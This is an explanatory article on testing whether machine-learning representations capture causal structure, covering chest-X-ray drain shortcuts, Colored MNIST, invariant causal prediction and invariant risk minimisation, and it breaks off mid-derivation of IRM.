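# Testing whether learned representations capture causal structure: invariance tests, domain generalisation benchmarks and their validity

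## What is tested: causal structure, environments and invariance

A machine-learning model turns its input into a representation, a set of numerical features that it uses to make predictions. Some features may track the process that produces the outcome, while others may only be correlated with the outcome in the training data, yet can lower the training error just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers take data from another hospital, year or experimental condition and check whether the relation between features and outcome, or the model's accuracy, stays the same. This practice rests on an older idea from econometrics and the philosophy of science, that causal relations continue to hold under changes that break mere correlations.

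### The chest-drain case

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that had learned to detect the condition from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.87, close to earlier published results. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. After he labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present, the AUC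 was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without.

The overall figure did not show this because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. A held-out sample from the same collection contains the same correlation the network learned. Doctors most need to find the patients without drains, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is evidence that the network detects drains, but not proof. As Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, cases with drains were more numerous and had more reliable labels, and untreated collapses may simply be harder to see. A sharper test deliberately breaks the link between drain and disease. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained networks on X-rays from another public collection, CheXpert, which they selected so that drain and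 disease went together in 75% of cases. They then tested the networks on an aligned set, in which patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and the others had none, and a misaligned set, in which this was reversed. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.995 on the aligned images and 0.226 on the misaligned ones. A value so far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked a treated patient with no visible collapse above a patient with an untreated collapse. There were only 100 test images, though the figures are averages over ten training runs.

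Any such test depends on accurate drain labels. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in a medical image-and-text model, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But in three of the five images they inspected by eye, a drain was visible although the automatic label recorded none. A small gap measured with such labels is weak evidence that a model ignores drains.

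### Causal models, interventions and environments

Drain and disease really do go together, so it takes some machinery to say what is wrong with a classifier that exploits the fact. The usual starting point is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. In the notation of Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, each equation has the form

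Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Nᵢ),

where Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Xᵢ, and Nᵢ for its noise. The arrow marks an assignment: the right-hand side produces the left, and not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, which most of this work assumes to have no loops.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. In the X-ray case, one equation makes the appearance of the lung depend on the disease, and another makes the presence of a drain depend on the disease and on how the hospital treats it. A hospital that X-rays patients on arrival, before any treatment, has a different equation for the drain but the same equation for the appearance of the lung.

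An environment, or domain, is a setting in which data are collected, with its own joint distribution of features and target. Each intervention on the causal model creates an environment. Some interventions would make useful prediction impossible, so Arjovsky and colleagues allow only those that keep the graph free of loops, leave the average of the target given its direct causes unchanged, and keep the target's noise within a finite range. The representation is a function Φ of the input X, and a classifier predicts the target from Φ(X). In its basic form, invariance means the distribution of the target given Φ(X) is the same in every environment.

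A causal feature is, or encodes, a direct cause of the target. An anti-causal feature is an effect of the target, as a symptom is of a disease. A spurious feature has a correlation with the target that helps in training but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. The labels can overlap because the first two describe a feature's position in the causal graph, while "spurious" describes how its correlation behaves. For example, a chest drain and the visible edge of a collapsed lung are both effects of the disease. The drain is also spurious because hospital routine links it to the disease, whereas the lung edge is linked by anatomy and is what a radiologist looks for.

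Whether a task is causal or anti-causal also depends on what the target is. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, treat the recognition of handwritten digits as anti-causal, because a person intends to write a 7 and the intention causes the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, add that the class "7" is a coarse summary of the brain states that move the hand. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a fictional student argues the opposite, that the pixels cause the label because human annotators look at the pixels before writing the label down. The other student answers that this fails when the label does not come from the image, as when an X-ray is paired with a biopsy result. CXR14's labels come from radiologists' reports, so the task is causal if the aim is to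 predict what the report says, but anti-causal if the aim is to predict the diagnosis, which is what a hospital wants.

### Why a mechanism should stay stable

The economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, illustrated the idea with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would give a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. A driver could use this relation, but it might fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of thermodynamics and friction would still hold, because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo said that the throttle relation has little autonomy and the physical laws have a great deal, and he credited the term to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. He defined a relation as more autonomous the wider the range of possible economic structures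 in which it holds. He thought autonomous relations were hard to find, because infinitely many relations can be derived from any system of equations, and one can tell the original from the derived only by knowing the real phenomena.

Schölkopf and colleagues brought a version of this into machine learning. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect, P(effect | cause), contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is the splicing of genetic sequences, where the basic machinery may be much the same across species even though the sequences differ. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) states the principle for whole systems: an intervention on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The assumption is plausible for physical processes but less obviously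 safe for institutions, where changing one rule often prompts changes in the others.

A small model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what the assumption buys. It has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂, of the target Y:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The environments differ only in σ². Regressing Y on its cause X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in all of them. Regressing Y on its effect X₂ gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when it is 20, but 0.17 when it is 0.1. X₂'s usefulness as a predictor changes because the variance of Y changes, even though the equation for X₂ stays the same. A model fitted to the two high-variance environments will put nearly all its weight on X₂ because that reduces its error there, and will do badly in the low-variance environment.

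The same thing happens in diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) = P(X | Y)P(Y)/P(X), so the probability of a disease given one of its effects depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and 5% of other patients do. If one patient in ten has a pneumothorax, a patient with a drain has a 64% chance of having the disease; if one in a hundred has it, the chance is 14%. The same calculation applies to the edge of the lung. Strict invariance is therefore a demanding standard for anti-causal problems, because even a sound diagnostic feature can fail it when the prevalence changes. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that even in the causal direction, a stable P(Y | X) does not guarantee stable accuracy, because a rule fitted to finite data may be poor where the training inputs were sparse.

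Philosophers studying explanation reached a similar view. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that a successful explanation must appeal to generalisations that stay stable under certain sorts of changes. Few relations survive every change. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who therefore cannot read. Skin colour makes a difference to literacy there, through what other people do, but the relation would vanish without the discrimination. A causal relation can be fragile, so a failed stability test does not by itself show that a feature was non-causal. Inferring causes from observed stability requires a theorem about invariant sets of features, which has its own assumptions.

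### Three things "captures causal structure" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts from causes of the target (or, in a diagnostic task, from effects that arise through a stable mechanism). This claim is about how the output depends on the input, so the right evidence is the model's behaviour, such as its accuracy in environments where the spurious correlation changes, or the change in its score when an experimenter edits a drain out of the image. Kina and Petersen's misaligned test provides this kind of evidence, and the ordinary network fails it.

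A much stronger claim is that the representation recovers the world's causal variables and their relations. For chest X-rays, that would mean separate features for, say, the state of the lung, the treatment and the scanner, along with the causal relations between them. Checking this requires data in which the true variables are known, usually from a simulator or a controlled apparatus, and an argument that the data were sufficient to determine those variables. Accuracy in new environments is at best a proxy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a condition for using it as one: the correlation between non-causal features and the label must reverse, or become much noisier, outside the training environments.

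The phrase can also refer to the model's own computation, where an internal feature may have a causal role in producing the output. The obvious test is to alter the internal activations and observe how the prediction changes. Showing that a feature is present is not enough to establish that it has a causal role. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the representations of six medical image-and-text models. A linear classifier predicted the patient's sex from one model's representations with an AUC of 0.98. They caution that this is not enough to conclude that the models use the information as a shortcut in other tasks.

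Kina and Petersen's network shows that a representation can contain information that the final score largely fails to reflect. They took the model with an AUC of 0.226 on misaligned images and recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The AUC rose to 0.73 on the misaligned images and fell to the same value on the aligned ones. Recalibration only rescales the scores and adds nothing from the image, so the representation must already have contained signs of the disease, which the drain outweighed in the final score. This recalibration requires knowing at test time whether each patient has a drain.

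### Colored MNIST

With real X-rays nobody can list every feature a network might exploit. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which the right answer is known, to try out invariant risk minimisation, a training method that seeks a representation for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. The task, Colored MNIST, starts from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and proceeds in three steps:

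1. Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, which gives the final label.
3. Each image gets a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that the colour is switched with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

Shape thus agrees with the final label 75% of the time everywhere, while the agreement of colour varies. A classifier that reads the digit perfectly and ignores colour, and one that knows only the colour code, would have these accuracies:

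| Classifier | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Access to both features does not help an ordinary learner, because the most accurate rule in training is to follow colour. Colour is right 85% of the time over the pooled training data, and it is right more often than shape where the two disagree. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and finds that the predictor from empirical risk minimisation (ordinary training, which minimises average error over the pooled data) is wrong 90% of the time once the colour correlation flips. The networks of Arjovsky and colleagues came close to this, with ordinary training giving 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment.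 Since no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% on the pooled data, the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels, and the 17.1% suggests that shape had a small influence. A network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.5% in the training environments and 73.0% in the test environment.

By construction, the digit causes the label and the label causes the colour, so shape is a causal feature and colour an anti-causal one. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes variants in which a similar correlation comes from a hidden confounder (an unobserved variable that influences both colour and label) or from selective sampling of the images. With selective sampling, the distribution of the label given the whole image is the same in every environment, although colour and label are still correlated. An evaluator who knows only that colour predicts the label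 cannot tell which of these causal structures produced the data.

The task can expose reliance on colour because the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test environment. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time there too, the colour-only classifier would have scored best. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds this fault in many popular benchmarks.

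In this small example too, one of the three claims can be true of a network while another is false. In a network that classifies by colour, the internal colour feature has a decisive causal role in the computation, but the network does not predict from a cause of the label. A network that classifies by shape does predict from a cause, and its accuracy holds in all three environments, but its representation may not encode colour or the arrow from label to colour. In that case, it has recovered only part of the causal model that generated the data.

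## What invariance across environments shows about causes

If nothing interferes with how a target responds to its direct causes, the distribution of the target given those causes is the same in every environment. An evaluator needs to reason in the other direction, from a stable relation to causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, gave a procedure for this with a known risk of error. Its guarantee depends on having a list of measured variables, such as gene activity or survey answers, and a neural network's representation does not supply one.

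### Invariant causal prediction

The method assumes that, for some set S* of the measured features, the target Y follows the same equation in every environment:

Y = g(X_S*, ε)

X_S* stands for the features in S*, and ε is noise that is independent of them and has the same distribution everywhere. The features themselves can have any distribution. In a structural causal model, the direct causes of Y form such a set if no environment changes the equation for Y and no hidden confounder links Y to its causes. The procedure has three steps:

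1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments, at a significance level α such as 5%.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the features that all the kept subsets have in common.

The empty set means predicting without any features, and it passes if Y itself has the same distribution everywhere.

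Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature is a direct cause. The method reports only the features shared by every subset that the test keeps. The set of direct causes is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test keeps this set, every reported feature must belong to it. Mistakes about other subsets don't weaken this guarantee, since wrongly keeping one can only remove features from the answer. The method therefore needs no correction for running thousands of tests. It does need a test whose actual error rate matches its stated one, which is hard to build for flexible models.

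The method can return an empty set, which is not evidence that the features include no causes. With only one environment the result is always empty, apart from testing errors, because there is no second environment in which the empty set could fail the invariance test. Adding environments can add to the set of causes that the method would find with unlimited data, but never shrink it. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues show that a separate intervention on every variable other than Y is enough to find all the direct causes. A single extra environment that randomly rescales the noise of all those variables at once is also enough.

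The evaluator does not need to know which variables an environment changed. Merging two environments by mistake makes causes harder to find but does not produce false ones. However, the grouping must not depend on Y or on anything that Y influences. For example, sorting patients into environments by how their treatment went would remove the guarantee against false causes.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear models. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, point out that tests on errors can miss a change in the regression coefficients, and require both the coefficients and the average squared error to stay the same. Checking only the coefficients would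 also be too lenient. In the three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, the coefficient on the cause is 1 in every environment, but the noise in Y differs. The full distribution of Y given its cause therefore changes, so no subset of variables passes and invariant causal prediction returns nothing. Invariant risk minimisation with squared error would accept the cause, because its condition concerns only the average of Y.

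Peters and colleagues checked the method on yeast, where experiments can show whether a reported cause is real. The data covered 6,170 genes in two environments. One consisted of 160 measurements of unmodified yeast, and the other of measurements of 1,479 strains, each missing one gene. When testing whether gene A influences gene B, they held out the strain missing A and then used it to check the prediction. A prediction counted as right if deleting A pushed the activity of B into the most extreme 1% at either end of its usual range. Six of the eight predictions they could check were right (75%), compared with 9.2% for random guessing. Each rival method got one or two of its top eight predictions right.

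This is good evidence that the reported genes have effects, though the check cannot distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. Peters and colleagues also discarded any target gene for which no subset fitted well, and the result depended on this safeguard. When they relaxed that requirement, the method made 21 predictions, and 9 were right.

In their second application, they looked for causes of obtaining a bachelor's degree in records of 4,739 American school pupils. They treated pupils living less than 10 miles from a four-year college and those living farther away as two environments. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of features, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's achievement test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had an effect clearly different from zero across all the passing subsets. Someone who had tested just one plausible subset and found it stable would have had one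 of these candidates, most of which must contain features that the full procedure does not identify as causes.

### One cause and one effect

A model with two features is small enough to work out completely. Let X₁ cause Y and let Y cause X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise
X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and both noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Given X₁ alone, the best prediction of Y is X₁, with an error variance of 1. X₂ acts as a second measurement of Y, whose error variance is that of its own noise, s. The best prediction from both weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance:

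prediction = (s·X₁ + X₂) / (1 + s)

When s is 1, this is (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an error variance of ½. The formula does not depend on the variance of X₁, so if the environments differ only in that variance, the distribution of Y given both features is the same in all of them. The set {X₁, X₂} therefore passes the invariance test even though X₂ is an effect of Y.

Now suppose that the variance of X₁ stays at 1 and the variance of the noise in X₂ changes from 1 to 4. The weights on X₁ and X₂ move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, so {X₁, X₂} fails. But Y has the same distribution, with variance 2, in both environments, so the empty set passes. Since the empty set and {X₁} have no feature in common, the method reports no features.

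The table gives the result for every subset when the variance of X₁, the noise variance of X₂, or both rise from 1 to 4.

| Features used | Only X₁ changes | Only the noise in X₂ changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | passes | fails |
| X₁ | passes | passes | passes |
| X₂ | fails | fails | fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | passes | fails | fails |
| **Common to all that pass** | X₁ | none | X₁ |

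Invariant causal prediction selects the cause, X₁, whenever the environments change it, and otherwise selects no features. A method that instead selects the most accurate subset of features that passes the invariance test correctly selects X₁ when the noise in X₂ changes. But when only X₁ changes, it selects both features, because adding X₂ halves the error.

### Which subsets pass in general

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) describes all the invariant subsets under three assumptions. The descendants of Y are the variables that Y influences, directly or through other variables.

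- **The target's own mechanism is untouched.** No environment changes the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise.
- **The environments expose descendants.** For any subset that includes a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that subset differs between at least two environments.
- **The environments expose each cause.** The same holds for any subset that leaves out a direct cause of Y.

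With PA(Y) for the direct causes and DE(Y) for the descendants, the invariant subsets are then exactly

{S : PA(Y) ⊆ S and S ∩ DE(Y) = ∅},

that is, those that contain all the direct causes and no descendant.

The last two assumptions state outright that the unwanted subsets fail, so it remains only to prove that all the others pass. The equation for Y uses only its direct causes and independent noise. Once the direct causes are known, any other variable that Y does not influence adds no information about Y, so including it leaves the distribution unchanged. If the two-feature example also had a variable Z that influenced X₁, or one unrelated to everything else, {X₁, Z} would pass along with {X₁}. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant subset and are contained in all the others, but they are not the only one. Patel confirmed this in simulations of eight random models with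 three direct causes among eight features. Subsets made of the direct causes and one other non-descendant of Y passed 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the sample size.

In the table, the environments that change only X₁ violate the second assumption, and those that change only the noise in X₂ violate the third. If there are no hidden confounders, the first assumption alone is enough for Peters and colleagues' guarantee that the common features are causes. The other two are needed to conclude that the smallest passing subset is exactly the set of direct causes.

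Changing every cause does not guarantee that the third assumption holds, because effects can cancel. Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes, A and B, where Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise. If A and the noise in B have the same distribution, then setting A to 0 in one environment and B to 0 in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set passes the invariance test even though an experimenter has manipulated both causes. Exact cancellation is unusual, but Patel describes a more ordinary form. If Y levels off at high values of its causes, a shift in one cause can push Y onto the flat part of the curve, where shifts in the others no longer affect it. An evaluator cannot rule this out from the data.

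Patel also compared two ways of choosing which features to report as causes. One reports the smallest subset that passes the test, and the other reports the features common to all subsets that pass. With 1,000 features and 2,000 samples, the smallest subset contained 0.62 false causes on average and the common features contained none. If the test wrongly accepts a small subset, the first method may report that subset, but the second can only lose features as a result. With 1,000 samples, however, the common features included 0.38 false causes on average, because the test sometimes rejected the true set of causes. These averages are rough because they come from only eight simulated models.

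Patel weakened the environments' effect on the causes and then removed it. The overlap between the common features and the true causes, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03, as the sets of common features became nearly empty rather than wrong.

### Choosing the most predictive stable features

Many methods for training stable predictors look for features that are both stable and accurate, but the resulting predictor can perform poorly in a new environment. In the two-feature example, such a method settles on (X₁ + X₂)/2 when the training environments differ only in X₁. If the noise in X₂ has variance s in a new environment, the error variance is (1 + s)/4. This is 0.5 in training but 1.25 when s is 4 and 2.5 when s is 9, while predicting from X₁ alone gives 1 throughout. The predictor is also a poor guide to changing the outcome, because raising X₂ by one unit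 raises the predicted value by half a unit but has no effect on Y.

Zhang and colleagues point out that invariant risk minimisation and five related methods may select features that are not causes, and may miss every true cause, unless the environments differ enough. For each feature, their own method searches all the subsets that leave it out and finds the most stable one. If even that subset is clearly unstable, the feature belongs to every invariant subset and must be a cause. In the first column of the table, every subset without X₁ fails, so X₁ is a cause. The subset {X₁} leaves out X₂ and still passes, so the method makes no claim about X₂.

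Choosing by a statistical score does not avoid the problem. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that several subsets will usually pass, and chooses the one with the best Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. This works well for excluding variables that add nothing to the prediction, such as Z above. But including X₂ halves the error variance, and with a reasonable amount of data that gain far outweighs the penalty for one more variable. In environments that change only X₁, the criterion would therefore select the effect together with the cause.

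The same risk applies to learned representations, because training usually produces only one, with no other subsets to compare it with. Patel notes that whether a representation Φ(X) passes depends only on the information it carries, not on how it arranges that information among its features. In the first column of the table, the single feature (X₁ + X₂)/2 passes because it contains everything that X₁ and X₂ reveal about Y. Yet it mixes a cause with an effect, and testing its stability in those environments cannot separate them. A representation that is the same for every input carries no information about Y, but it also passes whenever the distribution of Y does not change.

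With chest X-rays, a representation can also pass an invariance test when it encodes only an effect of the disease. Suppose that the image shows only effects of the disease, and that two hospitals have the same share of patients with a collapsed lung but differ in how often they fit chest drains. A representation that encodes only the edge of the lung passes, and one that also encodes the drain fails, so the comparison is useful for detecting the drain. But the edge of the lung passes only because the disease is equally common in both hospitals. The empty set of features passes for the same reason, so invariant causal prediction would correctly report no causes.

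Passing an invariance test is therefore evidence about causes only to the extent that the environments would have made a non-causal representation fail. Dittrich and Kinne (2025) attach a similar condition to a broader claim about learning. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, they argue that pressure to compress information leads both brains and neural networks towards features that are stable under shifts, but they expect those features to match causal mechanisms only where the environments supply many interventions and the mechanisms can change separately. In the example, even many interventions would not be enough if they all changed only X₁, because X₂ would stay in the representation.

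### Indirect causes and hidden variables

A stable feature can also be an indirect cause of the target. Suppose that Z influences X₁, X₁ influences Y, and the environments change only Z. Both {Z} and {X₁} pass the invariance test, because knowing either one makes the environment irrelevant to Y. The two sets share no feature, so invariant causal prediction returns nothing. An evaluator who tested only Z would find a stable predictor that is not a direct cause and that would fail if an environment changed how X₁ depends on Z.

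Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, derive a formula for which direct causes of Y invariant causal prediction can find with unlimited data. The formula assumes no hidden variables, no exact cancellations and no direct effect of the environment on Y. The method then finds a direct cause of Y in two situations: the environment acts directly on that cause, or it acts directly on another direct or indirect cause of Y that the first cause directly influences. An evaluator who can sketch a plausible causal graph can use the formula before collecting data to check whether the available environments could reveal any direct causes.

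Mogensen and colleagues also propose a less strict answer. They take every passing subset that would fail if any member were removed, and combine these subsets. In the example this gives Z and X₁. The combined set contains only direct and indirect causes, and two passing subsets with nothing in common do not make it empty. But the test must be good at rejecting subsets that are not invariant, which the original guarantee does not require.

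Hidden confounders cause a different problem, since they can make a true cause fail. Let H be a hidden variable that influences both a feature X and the target:

X = Z + H + noise
Y = X + H + noise

Let H and the noise terms have variance 1, and let the variance of Z be 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. Regressing Y on its direct cause X gives a coefficient of 1.33 in the first environment and 1.17 in the second, because X is correlated with H and this correlation weakens when Z varies more. So {X} fails, even though the equation for Y is the same in both environments. {Z} passes, with a coefficient of 1 and an error variance of 6 in both environments, and {Z, X} also passes. The method therefore returns Z, which affects Y only through X.

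Peters and colleagues discuss a graph with the same pattern and prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. If there are no exact cancellations, the features common to all the invariant subsets are still direct or indirect causes of Y, even with hidden confounders. In this example, the method wrongly identifies Z as a direct cause, although changing Z would still change Y. If the environments changed X itself and Z were unmeasured, no subset would pass and the method would identify no causes. The schooling result is open to the same doubt because an unrecorded trait such as ambition could raise both a pupil's test score and the chance of a degree, in which case the original guarantee would not apply.

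One remedy is a weaker form of invariance, defined by Peters and colleagues, which requires only some coefficient γ for which Y − γX has the same distribution in every environment. In the example, the true cause passes with γ = 1, because this leaves H plus noise. But Z also passes, and the two subsets again have no variable in common, so the method names no false cause but does not identify the true one either. Peters and colleagues prove that an environment that adds independent random variation to every feature would be enough to identify the direct causes. The weaker test is also much harder to run, because ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficient.

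Borriero and colleagues show that whether a hidden variable breaks invariance depends on where it sits, although *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) states broadly that hidden variables break it. If X influences Y through an unmeasured intermediate step, X takes the place of the direct cause, and the distribution of Y given X stays the same as long as no environment interferes with that step. In a simulation with eight measured and three hidden variables, none of which confounded the targets and their causes, their procedure recovered the correct causal structure in 92% of 50 runs. If there is a hidden confounder, only the weaker form of invariance holds. A feature that fails the ordinary test may therefore be a real cause whose link to the target is confounded, and the test result alone cannot distinguish it from a spurious feature.

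## Measuring invariance in a learned representation

Invariant causal prediction tests many subsets of named variables. With a neural network, an evaluator usually has one representation Φ(X), one predictor f(X) built on it, and data from a few environments. The evaluator can check whether some relation between the representation, the target Y and the environment E holds. Researchers call several such relations "invariance", and a good representation can satisfy one of them while violating the others.

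### Six conditions to test

In the table, Rₑ(f) is the risk (average loss) of the predictor f in environment e, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The last column shows when a constant representation would pass. A constant representation is the same for every input, so it carries no information.

| Condition | Formula, for all environments e and e′ | A constant passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Stable target given the features | Pₑ(Y ∣ Φ(X)) = Pₑ′(Y ∣ Φ(X)), or Y ⊥ E ∣ Φ(X) | Y has the same distribution everywhere |
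| Equal conditional means | 𝔼ₑ[Y ∣ Φ(X)] = 𝔼ₑ′[Y ∣ Φ(X)] | Y has the same mean everywhere |
| Equal risk | Rₑ(f) = Rₑ′(f) | the constant prediction has the same loss everywhere |
| Calibration in every environment | 𝔼ₑ[Y ∣ f(X) = p] = p | the prediction equals the mean of Y everywhere |
| Stable features | Pₑ(Φ(X)) = Pₑ′(Φ(X)), or Φ(X) ⊥ E | always |
| Stable features given the target | Pₑ(Φ(X) ∣ Y) = Pₑ′(Φ(X) ∣ Y), or Φ(X) ⊥ E ∣ Y | always |

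Requiring equal conditional means is weaker than requiring a stable target distribution, because the noise in Y can still change. The two requirements are equivalent for a yes-or-no target coded as 0 and 1, because its mean determines its distribution. Calibration requires equal means conditional on the model's score, and also requires those means to equal the score. For example, among patients given a 70% probability of disease, 70% should have it in every hospital.

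Equal risk is the idea behind V-REx (variance risk extrapolation), a training method that adds the variance of the risks to the ordinary training loss:

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)),

where m is the number of training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In Colored MNIST the two labels are about equally common in all three environments, so a constant representation, which ignores the image, can pass all six conditions. A stability result therefore means little without an accuracy figure. More varied environments can make a constant representation fail the first four conditions, but they cannot make it fail the last two.

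### Which condition suits which problem

Three small cases, each with two hospitals and one feature worth keeping, show how the choice of condition decides the result.

- **Causal.** An exposure causes a disease in 20% of exposed people, against 5% of others. Half of the patients at hospital A and a tenth at hospital B were exposed.
- **Anti-causal.** The edge of a collapsed lung is visible in 90% of patients who have the condition and appears to be visible in 10% of those who do not. Half of the patients at A and a tenth at B have it.
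- **Confounded.** The risk of disease is 10%, plus 40 points for an exposure and another 40 points for an unrecorded factor that also raises the heart rate. The exposure is unrelated to the factor, and half of the patients at both hospitals were exposed. A quarter of the patients at A and three quarters at B have the factor. The representation should encode the exposure and ignore the heart rate.

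Each cell gives the figures for A and B.

| Problem | Disease rate among patients with the feature (Y ⊥ E ∣ Φ) | Share of patients with the feature (Φ ⊥ E) | Share of diseased patients with the feature (Φ ⊥ E ∣ Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | **20%, 20%** | 50%, 10% | 80%, 31% |
| Anti-causal | 90%, 50% | 50%, 18% | **90%, 90%** |
| Confounded | 60%, 80% | **50%, 50%** | 75%, 67% |

Each of these features satisfies one condition and fails the other two. The standard test, Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), would therefore reject the edge of the lung.

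A test for equal risk would also reject the exposure in the causal case. The best prediction from the exposure has a mean squared error of 0.104 at A and 0.059 at B, because B has more patients whose outcome is easy to predict. Similarly, in the three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of the cause X₁ changes between environments, so methods that force the features to have the same distribution everywhere discard it. The error of the causal predictor also changes, from 10 to 20, so a test for equal risk would reject that predictor too.

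*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) pairs the conditions with causal structures as the table does. Its hospital example has symptoms that the disease causes, biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs that respond to both the disease and unrecorded severity. The pairing covers only some kinds of confounding. The true cause fails all three conditions in the previous section's example, where a hidden variable influenced both the cause and the target, and the environments changed the cause.

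Their method tries to choose the condition from the data. It measures how badly a representation violates each of the three conditions using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. For the conditions with a "given" part, it first regresses both variables on the third, then measures the dependence between the residuals. During training, the method shifts weight towards the condition with the smallest violation. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means discarding useful information.

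That reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- One of the three structures generated the whole data set. Behnam and Wang argue that no others are possible if the learner sees only X, Y and E, and if the environment acts through hidden confounders and does not directly alter the relation between X and Y.
- The environments differ in P(X), in P(X | Y) and in P(Y | X).
- For the two conditional tests, each variable is a function of the one it is regressed on plus independent noise.

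The X-ray case shows why the environments must vary. If the disease is equally common in every hospital, a representation with Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y also satisfies the other two conditions, and the structures cannot be distinguished from the data. The noise assumption is harder to defend. When the target is a yes-or-no label, the remainder after regression has a different set of possible values for each predicted probability, so it cannot be independent of the representation unless the representation predicts nothing. The consistency result for the conditional tests therefore does not cover ordinary classification. Behnam and Wang nonetheless report that the method recovered the true structure on synthetic and partly synthetic data and did better on Colored MNIST than methods with a fixed condition. The theory also does not cover data sets like their own hospital example, in which one patient record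 contains all three structures.

### Deriving invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims at equal conditional means. Arjovsky and colleagues write the predictor as a classifier w applied to the representation, and ask for the most accurate pair whose classifier is optimal in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) for every e.

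For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the mean of Y given Φ(X). One classifier can therefore be optimal everywhere only if those means agree wherever the environments overlap. The problem is hard to solve directly because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version in four steps:

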